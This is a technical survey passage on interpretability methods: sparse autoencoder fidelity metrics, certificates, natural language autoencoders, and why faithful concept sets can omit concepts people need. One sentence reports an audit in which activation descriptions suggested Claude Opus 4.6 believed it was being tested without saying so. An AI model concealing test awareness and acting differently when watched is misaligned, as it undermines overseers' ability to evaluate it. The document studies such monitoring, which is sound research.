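Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, expressed added loss as an equivalent reduction in training computation. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao, a researcher, replied that he agreed the zero baseline gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the conversion is difficult because the right curve is hard to find, and that he usually used plain added loss.

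The conversion also shows why the same added loss is worse for a better model. Suppose that 1.7 nats of the loss come from the unpredictability of text and the rest halves whenever training computation grows a hundredfold. Raising the loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats is then equivalent to dividing training computation by 3, while raising it from 2.0 to 2.5 is equivalent to dividing it by almost 700. In the example with 97% recovered, the extra 0.2 nats is equivalent to dividing training computation by 2.6.

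### How much the layer matters

Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and these recovered 99.3 to 99.5% of the loss. But about 1,300 to 1,400 features were active per token, while the activation has only 2,304 entries. Accurate reconstruction is much easier with so many active features, and no reader could follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

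The Qwen3 autoencoders were limited to about 80 or 160 active features. Variance explained was substantial throughout Qwen3-1.7B, with one exception in an early layer. Added loss varied much more. For the residual stream, it was small in the first two layers, rose markedly over the next few and then gradually shrank. Doubling the number of active features hardly changed the variance explained but generally reduced the added loss. So the close link between reconstruction error and fidelity error that Kůr and colleagues found near the end of an image classifier does not seem to hold throughout a language model.

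*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives exact figures for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Loss is in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats. The last column shows loss recovered, calculated here from the paper's results with uniform guessing (16.97 bits) as the baseline instead of a zeroed activation.

| Layer | Loss with rebuilt activation (original: 5.29) | Same top token as the original | Loss recovered |
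|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 41% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 71% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 78% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 78% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 92% |

Replacing the activation at layer 30 with its rebuilt version recovers 92% of the loss but changes the model's most likely next token a third of the time. The same replacement at layer 4 preserves almost none of the model's predictions.

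The test may have been harsher than ordinary use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, whether or not the autoencoder was trained with that limit, and used texts only 32 tokens long. The comparison between layers is therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

An early layer could do badly because its reconstruction is worse or because more layers follow that can magnify an error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and rebuilt computations immediately after the swap and again after each of the next few layers. For swaps in early layers, the difference was noticeable immediately and became severe within one or two layers. For swaps in late layers, it started small and hardly grew. Both causes therefore contributed. GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, showed little difference between layers, so the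 pattern in Llama-3-8B does not hold for all models.

### What a certificate guarantees

Good results on a sample of text could be due to luck, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derived a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text, which they calculate using the autoencoder. If the limit is low enough, they conclude that the rebuilt activations preserve enough of the model's predictive behaviour to be informative about the model itself.

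They first run the autoencoder on a separate collection of text and record every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. From then on, the autoencoder may use only this pool. On new text, they measure the loss with rebuilt activations, the average change in loss that the swap causes, and the mismatch rate, which is the share of texts that call for a feature outside the pool. Apart from sampling error,

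original loss ≤ loss with rebuilt activations + average change in loss + Δ × mismatch rate

where Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Ordinary loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. The researchers therefore mix the model's probabilities half and half with uniform guessing, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

At layer 30, the sum is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.003, or about 7.17 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, sampling error adds 0.75, so the limit is 7.92 bits. This limit holds with 95% probability if the test sequences are independent random draws from the same source as the new text and the researchers fixed the model, the autoencoder and the pool beforehand. It does not apply to other kinds of text.

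Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the limit is below the loss of uniform guessing. They also calculated a stricter limit that allows for every other pool of the same size. The table shows the smallest samples they tried, between 2,000 and about 5,000 sequences, at which the stricter limit was also below that loss. All figures are in bits.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
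|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss, original | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Measured loss, rebuilt activations | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Limit without the autoencoder | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Limit through the autoencoder | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter limit through the autoencoder | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

Leaving out the autoencoder gives a tighter upper bound on the model's loss. Including it is useful because the certificate then fails if the autoencoder is bad enough. For Llama-3-8B, the certificates for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would fail with any amount of test data.

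But an autoencoder can be quite bad and still pass. The formula counts the loss added by the swap twice, so the limit is roughly the original loss plus twice the added loss. Llama-3-8B's loss is 5.3 bits and uniform guessing has a loss of 17.0, so an autoencoder could add up to about 5.8 bits and pass, given enough data and few mismatches. Layer 20 passed, although the model's most likely token stayed the same only 36% of the time. Like loss recovered, the certificate compares the autoencoder with an uninformed predictor.

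Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal stress that a certificate also doesn't establish anything about what the features mean. In one experiment they kept each token's concept scores but assigned them to randomly chosen features, and the damage increased substantially in all three models. Reproduction therefore depends on which features are active, not just how many. But a dictionary of meaningless directions could pass that test too, because reassigning the scores would also disrupt its reconstructions.

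### Does better reproduction bring better explanations?

SAEBench, the collection of tests that Chanin examined, measures both reproduction and comprehensibility. Its measure of comprehensibility is an automated interpretability score, similar to the GPT-4 measure that Li and colleagues tested. A language model describes a feature, then uses that description to predict whether the feature is active in each text. The score is the share of texts for which it predicts correctly.

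Ghosh and colleagues found that the autoencoder that best reproduces a model's predictions may not have the most understandable features. They trained autoencoders on either a random selection of activations or one chosen to be as varied as possible. Random selection preserved the model's predictions better, but varied selection had the higher interpretability score in 79% of matched comparisons. In one pair trained on 25 million tokens, the autoencoder trained on the random selection recovered 99.5% of the loss and scored 0.704 for interpretability, while the one trained on the varied selection recovered 99.2% and scored 0.718. These differences are small.

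A high interpretability score does not guarantee a useful feature either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and tested how well the autoencoders' features could steer those models. To steer with a "cake" feature, for example, they add a multiple of its direction to the activation while the model writes. Another language model then gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

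Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.30. In a random pair of the 90 autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear relationship among those with more than 500.

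Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and interpretability scores disappeared. One likely reason is that the interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on how the feature affects the output, which the description may not cover.

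An average over all features can also hide problems in the most important ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked the features in each by dominance, a feature's average share of the total of all concept scores. The ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of that total, although dictionaries contain thousands of features.

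Zhang and Wang first had to change the interpretability test. A feature might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles but be active on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates will get a perfect score, because "inactive" is always the right prediction. Their test, DAME, instead gives a language model the description and three texts on which the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active. The language model has to put them in the right order, which it would do one time in six by guessing. DAME scored the correct description above one that swapped strong and moderate activity for all 80 artificial features tested. Tests that only check whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

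The language model found the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for some types of autoencoder, but in two of the seven types dominant features did no worse. In the typical autoencoder, dominant features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7) as the average active feature.

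In one autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "its" and "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but only 7 tokens activated both. Yet adding either feature's direction to the activation changed the model's output in almost the same way. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A reader of the two descriptions would assume that the features do different things. Sharding need not increase the reconstruction error or the number of active features, so the usual measures can miss it.

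Dominance measures how large a feature's scores are, but the later layers may not use a highly active feature, as in the example of the St Bernard on grass. The finding that dominant features are less clear therefore applies to the largest terms in the reconstruction, which may not be the features that determine the prediction. The average gap is also small, at 2.3 percentage points.

### Similar predictions from different features

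Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations from different features. One might have a direction a for "French" and a direction b for "verb", and represent a French verb as a + b. The other might also have a feature for French verbs with the direction a + b, and use a and b only for other French words and other verbs. The later layers receive the same activation in both cases, so variance explained, added loss and loss recovered are identical. The penalty on active features would favour the second dictionary, which needs only one feature for a French verb, but that does not show that the model treats French verbs as a single concept.

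Ghosh and colleagues measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired every feature with one in the reference to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same reference feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. The table shows the proportion of shared features for two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK autoencoders limit the number of active features across a batch of tokens, while ReLU autoencoders only penalise active features.

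| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 25 or 50 million tokens, the autoencoders generally came very close to the reference in loss recovered, but most of their features did not meet the criterion. The 0.7 threshold is strict. In a looser comparison, the two pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of the BatchTopK features, even with 5 million tokens. But such partners can mean different things. In one ReLU pair with medium similarity, one feature was described as being about medical topics such as cancer, and its partner as being about mathematical expressions and code.

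More data would not necessarily remove the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as both grow, a reduced sample and the full data lead to the same features, but the proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. They cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and got substantially different features.

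The instability may matter less than it appears from these figures. According to another study that Ghosh and colleagues cite, features that change between training runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in groups of directions that recur. If so, a reader could trust that the model represents something in the space a group covers, but not the way one autoencoder divides that space. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether a feature reappears in other training runs before drawing scientific conclusions from it.

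### Explanations in plain text

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to break a whole model down into components. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift towards problems with more direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's shift towards work that can help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers complete accounts of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve so far, and translating activations into text tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

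*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's method for translating activations into English. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description, which takes the place of the concept scores. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The two models train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that variance explained can measure how faithful the descriptions are and allows comparisons across models and stages of training.

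Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, but they found that descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers used independent methods to check such findings.

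Like the trained decoder in the completeness score, the reconstructor can learn to compensate for a poor description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor and the model that writes the descriptions both first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. A good summary of the text may be enough to rebuild much of an activation, even if it doesn't describe what the model being explained is doing with that text.

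Another weakness is that each description only has to match one activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training does not require a description to rule out other accounts of that activation. Suppose the activations for "Paris" and "Lyon" have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Given the description "a French city", the reconstructor could return an activation halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.995 to each. The description would score almost perfectly without revealing which city the model had represented.

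In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) address confabulation, in which a description contains claims that the activation does not support. They argue that rebuilding a single activation is too weak a test, because descriptions with different meanings can receive the same reward. For example, if an activation were a single number, one description might leave −1 and +1 equally likely, while another might give 0 a probability of ¾ and −2 and +2 a probability of ⅛ each. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, although the first description rules out 0 and the second makes it the most likely value. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead rewards a description for the whole range of activations it allows. In tests on three families of language models, it limited the growth of confabulation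 during training and kept the gains in usefulness.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, used no reconstructor and instead trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone can check a text by running it through the original model and measuring how closely its activation matches the direction. The texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features that Feng had held back from training, and they matched new activations better than texts from a search of existing documents or from a natural language autoencoder. But this check applies only to the texts themselves, and a reader still has to work out what they have in common, as with the image patches that illustrate a visual concept.

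## Why might the most faithful concept set leave out concepts that people need?

A concept set can reproduce a model's outputs well and still lack concepts that its readers need, because reproduction scores do not reward a concept for being recognisable or for answering anyone's question. The argument has three premises:

1. Among sets of a given size, a reproduction score favours the one whose concept scores carry the most information about the model's outputs.
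2. People need concepts that they recognise and that answer the questions they ask.
3. Nothing guarantees that the same set meets both requirements.

The set with the highest score may therefore omit concepts that people need. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

Several papers make parts of this argument. Yeh and colleagues suggested that a network with complete but incoherent concepts may rely on things that are hard to explain, and they called the poor interpretability of PCA's directions a major bottleneck. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* states the third premise for sparse autoencoders, that training rewards reconstruction from a few directions whether or not anyone can understand them. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) say that perfectly mimicking a model doesn't make it more interpretable if people can't understand the explanation.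 *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which tested explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes the result as a dilemma between accurate explanations that nobody can use and readable stories only loosely connected to the model.

How researchers build their methods also supports the third premise. Yeh and colleagues needed two extra terms to make their concepts coherent and distinct. The training of natural language autoencoders penalizes descriptions that drift too far from the initial writing style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* attributes the descriptions' fluent English to this penalty and to the initial training on summaries, not to the reconstruction objective.

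### What people look for in an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. One experiment in the review used a story about a fatal car accident. The story contained more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people explain such an accident with only a few of them.

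One way people choose an explanation is to ask why one thing happened rather than another and look for a difference between the two. In Miller's example, having six legs does not explain why a program labelled a picture "fly" rather than "beetle", because beetles have six legs too. A difference such as the black tips of a hare's ears might explain why a classifier chose "rabbit" rather than "hare".

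A concept that separates only two classes adds little to a reproduction score. Suppose there are 50 equally common classes and ear tips only help to separate rabbits from hares. The concept then matters for 4% of the images. A decoder without it would still get half of those right by guessing, so ear tips add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. Fur adds far more because it helps to separate dozens of classes, but it does not help people understand why the network chose rabbit over hare.

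People also prefer explanations that cite abnormal causes. Most people would say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Both were necessary, but oxygen is present at every launch. Miller notes that people prefer this explanation even though the role of oxygen is more certain.

Leaving out causes can make an explanation less helpful for understanding a program. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave users explanations of a program's song recommendations. The explanations varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Covering more causes improved people's understanding of the program more than correctness did, although incorrect explanations reduced trust. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least.

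But what people prefer is not always what they need. In another experiment from the review, people explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose a single disease over a combination of several, even when they had information showing that the combination was more likely. The second premise is therefore more convincing if "need" means what a task requires, such as checking a model for bias, than if it means what readers find satisfying. Miller also treats truth, or at least apparent truth, as necessary for a good explanation, so research on how people select causes does not justify adding causes that played no part.

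### One blend in place of four concepts

A simple calculation shows how a score can favour a concept without a name. Let a classifier's rabbit score be the sum of four concept scores, for fur, ears, whiskers and grass, which vary independently and each have a variance of 1. The variance of the sum is 4. The covariance of fur with the sum is 1, so the share of the output's variance that fur explains is

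1² / (1 × 4) = 25%

The same holds for the other three. A direction that blends all four equally has the score (fur + ears + whiskers + grass) / 2. This is half the rabbit score, so it explains 100% of the variance. If the set may contain only one concept, the blend explains 75 percentage points more of the variance than any named concept. The named concepts match the blend only when the set includes all four.

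The blend is just the rabbit score renamed, so a reader who sees it won't learn that the classifier relies partly on grass. Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation has the same weakness.

Choosing directions by reconstruction error instead would not recover the named concepts. The blend has a variance of 1, just like each of the four concepts, so PCA would not favour fur over the blend. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) shows that PCA is certain to find the original concepts if they are uncorrelated, lie in perpendicular directions and have different variances. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, doesn't need perpendicular directions or different variances, but the concepts must be independent and at most one of them may be normally distributed.

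Neither result covers correlated concepts, which are common in photographs. Leemann and colleagues describe a network that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds. To understand this mistake, a reader needs "darkness" as a separate concept. Their methods find correlated concepts by using the way images are composed. For example, a change to a bird's wings affects different pixels from a change to its head. In experiments with known concepts, the concepts these methods found matched the true ones up to 29% better than those found by competing methods. Separate concepts can therefore be recovered, but only with assumptions that are not part of a reproduction score.

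### Different concepts with the same completeness

If the decoder may be any function, the completeness score cannot distinguish a set of named concepts from a scrambled version of it. Let s be the list of concept scores for an input and M any invertible matrix. The remixed scores are t = Ms, and each of them is the score of a new direction that combines the old ones. For every decoder D that works from s, define a decoder for the remixed scores by

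D′(t) = D(M⁻¹t)

Then D′(t) = D(M⁻¹Ms) = D(s), so the two decoders return the same activation for every input. Any accuracy that a decoder can reach from s can therefore also be reached from t, and the reverse holds by the same argument with M⁻¹ in place of M. So the best accuracies are equal, and so are the completeness scores.

For instance, a photograph with a fur score of 4 and an ears score of 2 has the remixed scores "fur plus ears" = 6 and "fur minus ears" = 2. A decoder can recover fur as (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and ears as (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. The remixed scores keep all the information, but a reader would struggle to say what "fur minus ears" means.

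The proof applies to the completeness score as Yeh and colleagues define it in their 2022 survey, where concept scores are plain inner products. The equality can fail in the 2020 version, which sets scores below a threshold to zero. For example, if the threshold is zero and two photographs have fur and ears scores of (1, 3) and (0, 4), their remixed scores are (4, −2) and (4, −4), which both become (4, 0). A decoder could then no longer distinguish the photographs, although it could using the original scores.

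But thresholding doesn't always favour the named concepts. If negative scores on a "brightness" direction show how dark a photograph is, the threshold erases the difference between −1 and −3. A remix that reverses the direction turns these scores into 1 and 3, so the threshold preserves the difference.

So when incoherent concepts have a high completeness score, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, but the concepts may also be combinations of understandable ones.

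If many sets have the same score, people can choose the most comprehensible one without lowering the score. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment with animal photographs, completeness stayed above 0.9 when the weights of their two extra terms were set anywhere from 2 to 20. The extra terms therefore left most of the completeness intact, at least on this one dataset.

### Rare concepts

The most faithful concept set can leave out a concept that decides only a few cases, because including it barely improves agreement with the model. For example, a model might judge loan applications by income and debt, but also refuse everyone who works for one small company. If this rule decides five of 10,000 applications, a set without "employer" can still agree with the model on 99.95% of them, and adding "employer" would correct at most five predictions. Another concept that slightly refines "income" might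 correct 50, so if there is room for only one more concept, the most faithful set would include that one instead of "employer".

For the five applicants, the employer is the whole explanation. It is also the kind of cause that people look for, because it is unusual, like a faulty seal. A rare concept adds less to the score, even though its rarity makes it more useful to the person asking.

### Redundant concepts

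When two concepts nearly always occur together, including both in a small set barely improves its score. Suppose a network decides by "dark background" alone, and "dark background" and "carved pumpkin" are either both present or both absent in 99% of photographs. A set with only "carved pumpkin" can then reproduce 99% of the decisions. "Dark background" would score only one percentage point higher, so a preference for readable patches could easily reverse the choice.

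If the two always occur together, even that small advantage disappears. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows this with a model that has two input variables, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The model outputs 1 if x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero. Their outputs always match, although the explanation uses the wrong variable.

This is a counterexample to what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They say that measures of fidelity rely on this assumption, but leave open whether it is valid.

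Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such an omission affects people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 recorded facts about defendants a model for bail decisions should use. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts they most wanted. The model was a list of readable rules, so the researchers could also show it to people directly.

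Next they built three other lists of rules that imitated the model. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Mention race and gender | Mention jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Participants who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
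| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second imitation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third imitation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Most people who saw rules without race and gender trusted the model, while almost nobody trusted it after seeing how it worked. The groups had only about ten members each, but the difference is very large. It arose even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

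The experiment shows that an imitation can agree closely with a model and still leave out something important. It doesn't show that searching for high agreement would cause such an omission, because Lakkaraju and Bastani left race and gender out on purpose. Of the three imitations, the one that included race and gender agreed with the model most often, so someone choosing by agreement alone would have picked it. But it beat the third imitation by only 0.7 percentage points, and a preference for shorter or more pleasing explanations could outweigh that difference. The rules also used recorded facts, and a reader would be even less likely to notice an omission among concepts taken from inside a neural network.

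### Constant concepts

A concept that is equally present in every test input adds nothing to a reproduction score. If all the test photographs show daylight scenes, the value for "daylight" never changes, and a decoder can include it as a constant. The concept set then scores just as well without "daylight", even if the network would fail completely on night scenes.

People often leave out such causes too. Miller calls this backgrounding. A condition that was also present in the comparison case, such as the oxygen at other shuttle launches, is still a cause but drops out of the explanation. The concepts that score best are therefore the ones a reader needs to understand why two daylight photographs got different labels, but they aren't enough to judge whether the network will work at night.

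Not every method drops constant concepts, as the always-active ones in FaCT show.

### Concepts that the model does not use

In the examples so far, the explanation left out a concept that the model used. Some definitions of faithfulness count this as a fault. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes one version of faithfulness as having no false negatives, meaning that the explanation leaves out nothing important. By that standard, an explanation of the bail model that omits race is unfaithful however well it predicts the model's outputs, and the problem is with the score that rates it as faithful.

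*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the idea of faithfulness doesn't fully specify how an explanation must relate to a model's behaviour. People who agree that an explanation should represent the model accurately still have to choose how to test this, so calling a concept set "the most faithful" always means the most faithful by a particular test.

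A concept may instead be missing because the model ignores it. Bhusal and colleagues consider it a mistake to assume that a network relies on the features people would use, such as a rabbit's head. If the network ignores the head, it is correct to leave it out of the explanation, even if the result is unfamiliar to people. Including the head would give a plausible but false reason for the prediction.

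Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of the harm this could do. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reasoned. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences. The danger extends beyond courts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

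The third imitation of the bail model is false in this way because it included jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. People trusted it more than the second imitation, which included neither, but the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance.

An explanation should not give a concept a positive importance score just because people want it. But leaving the concept out doesn't tell the reader that the network ignores it. If an explanation lists "fur" and "grass" but not "head", the network may ignore heads, or "head" may be redundant, too rare to include, or mixed into another concept. The reader can tell these apart only if the explanation lists "head" with an importance of zero.

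Readers may otherwise guess at what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites evidence that a very comprehensible explanation, even an accurate one, can lead people to infer things it does not cover. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants ask about the bail model and explore it through different explanations, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model among those who saw the model itself.

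A concept with zero importance doesn't improve a reproduction score. In SURF, for example, such a concept adds nothing to the sum and leaves every prediction unchanged. The reader has to ask about these concepts, as in TCAV, where the user proposes the concept to test. Because a concept set can omit them and still have high completeness, it makes sense to test further concepts even when completeness is high.

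A zero weight also needs testing, because in the example with x₁ and x₂ the explanation gives zero weight to the only input the model uses.

### Larger sets, simpler decoders and other test inputs

The first premise compares sets of a given size. If the set can be as large as necessary, including one concept no longer means leaving out another, so even the employer concept, which decides five loan applications, can be included. But a larger set is harder for the reader to use, because people can only reason with a limited number of concepts. A larger set also doesn't make named concepts score higher than a remix of them, because the proof works for any number of concepts.

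Requiring a simple decoder weakens the third premise, because part of what makes an explanation comprehensible then counts towards the score. But requiring a linear decoder is not enough, because if D is linear, so is D′, and the remixed concepts still score as well as the named ones. SURF's weighted sum has the same weakness. For example, if a rabbit score is fur + ears, the importance scores for "fur" and "ears" are both 1. If the concepts are instead "fur plus ears" and "fur minus ears", their importance scores are 1 and 0. Both versions give the same prediction.

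A stricter rule would let each output depend on only a few concepts. If one class depends on fur and another on ears, this rule selects the named concepts, because they need one concept per class and the remix needs two. It selects the blend instead if a single class depends on fur + ears. The rule therefore favours the quantities that the model's outputs depend on most directly, whether or not people have names for them.

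The most faithful set leaves out rare, redundant and constant concepts because of the test inputs, so a simpler decoder would not restore them. Testing on different inputs could, such as night-time photographs, carved pumpkins in daylight or more applicants from the small company. The table shows which changes help with each cause of omission.

| Why the concept is missing | Larger set | Few concepts per output | Test inputs that vary the concept separately |
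|---|---|---|---|
| A blend replaces it | makes room for it, but does not favour it | can make the problem worse | no effect |
| A remix scores equally well | no effect | helps if outputs depend on named concepts separately | no effect |
| It is rare | helps | no effect | helps |
| It is redundant | helps if it ever decides a case alone | no effect | helps |
| It is constant | no effect | no effect | helps |

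## What happens to the concepts when an explanation is optimised for faithfulness?

Changing how closely an explanation must match a model can replace most of the explanation's concepts, but a closer match does not consistently make them less recognisable. In one experiment on photographs of bedrooms, requiring a closer match replaced "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" with "bed", "building" and "pillow".

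### Two requirements in one formula

That experiment used UFO, a method that Ramaswamy and colleagues designed so that users can set faithfulness and comprehensibility separately. UFO explains an image classifier with concepts that people have labelled in a collection of photographs. One function turns the network's activation into concept scores, and another turns the concept scores into predicted outputs. UFO chooses both functions, and a limited number of concepts, to minimise

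λ₁ · (mismatch between predicted outputs and the model's outputs) + λ₂ · (mismatch between concept scores and people's labels)

The first term rewards faithfulness, and the second ties the "bed" score to photographs that contain beds. Both functions are linear, so each predicted output is a weighted sum of concept scores, and the weights serve as importance scores.

The strictest form of faithfulness would require the explanation to match the model on every possible image, which nobody can compute. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested two weaker forms, using only the labelled photographs. The first compares the scores of all classes, which suits a developer looking for faults. The second is looser and only requires the explanation to give a high probability to the class that the model predicted.

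They also defined three levels of comprehensibility, which differ in the values a concept can have:

- Binary values record whether a bed is present or absent.
- Probabilities allow statements such as "bed: 0.74".
- Unrestricted values can be any number.

At the binary level, UFO uses people's labels directly instead of the network's activation, so it only has to find the weights that best predict the network's outputs from those labels.

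Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that people find binary values easiest to reason with, but they did not test the explanations on anyone. Their experiment therefore compares the explanations' faithfulness with a design choice that should help readers, rather than with a measure of how well people understood them.

### An uneven trade-off

The researchers explained three versions of a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs showing 365 kinds of scene. The first version distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes, and the second sorted scenes into 16 groups. The third recognised all 365 kinds, but the researchers explained only the 20 most common. The concept labels came from ADE20k, a set of 19,733 photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, colours and textures. An explanation could use 16 concepts for the indoor/outdoor model and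 32 for the other two.

The table shows the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's, where lower is better.

| Concept values | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to all scores | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to predicted class | 16 groups, fitted to all scores | 16 groups, fitted to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
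| Unrestricted | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the model with 365 classes, moving from binary to unrestricted values reduced the distance from 4.12 to 2.20 when the explanation was fitted to all scores, and from 60.43 to 23.80 when it was fitted to the predicted class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. The explanations fitted to all scores partly support this, because unrestricted values gave the smallest distance for all three models. But probabilities, which are supposed to be less understandable and more faithful than binary values, did worse than binary values on the indoor/outdoor model. For explanations fitted to the predicted class, unrestricted values were the worst for the indoor/outdoor model, and probabilities were the best for both models in the table.

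The distances for explanations fitted to the predicted class are weak evidence either way. They presumably compare class scores before they are converted to probabilities, since two sets of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart. Such a distance, like SURF's class-score error, grows when every score shifts by the same amount, and fitting an explanation only to the predicted class does not require it to match the general level of the scores.

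A simpler explanation cannot fit the data better than a more complex one if it is a special case of it. Any explanation with 16 concepts is also an explanation with 32, of which 16 have a weight of zero, so the best set of 32 fits at least as well. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), an earlier paper by the UFO team, found that explanations with more concepts accounted for more of a model's predictions. Kumar and Ahuja write that simplifying an explanation inevitably reduces faithfulness, but UFO's binary explanations are not special cases of its unrestricted ones, because people's labels can contain information that no linear function of the activation provides. Only an experiment can therefore show which level is more faithful.

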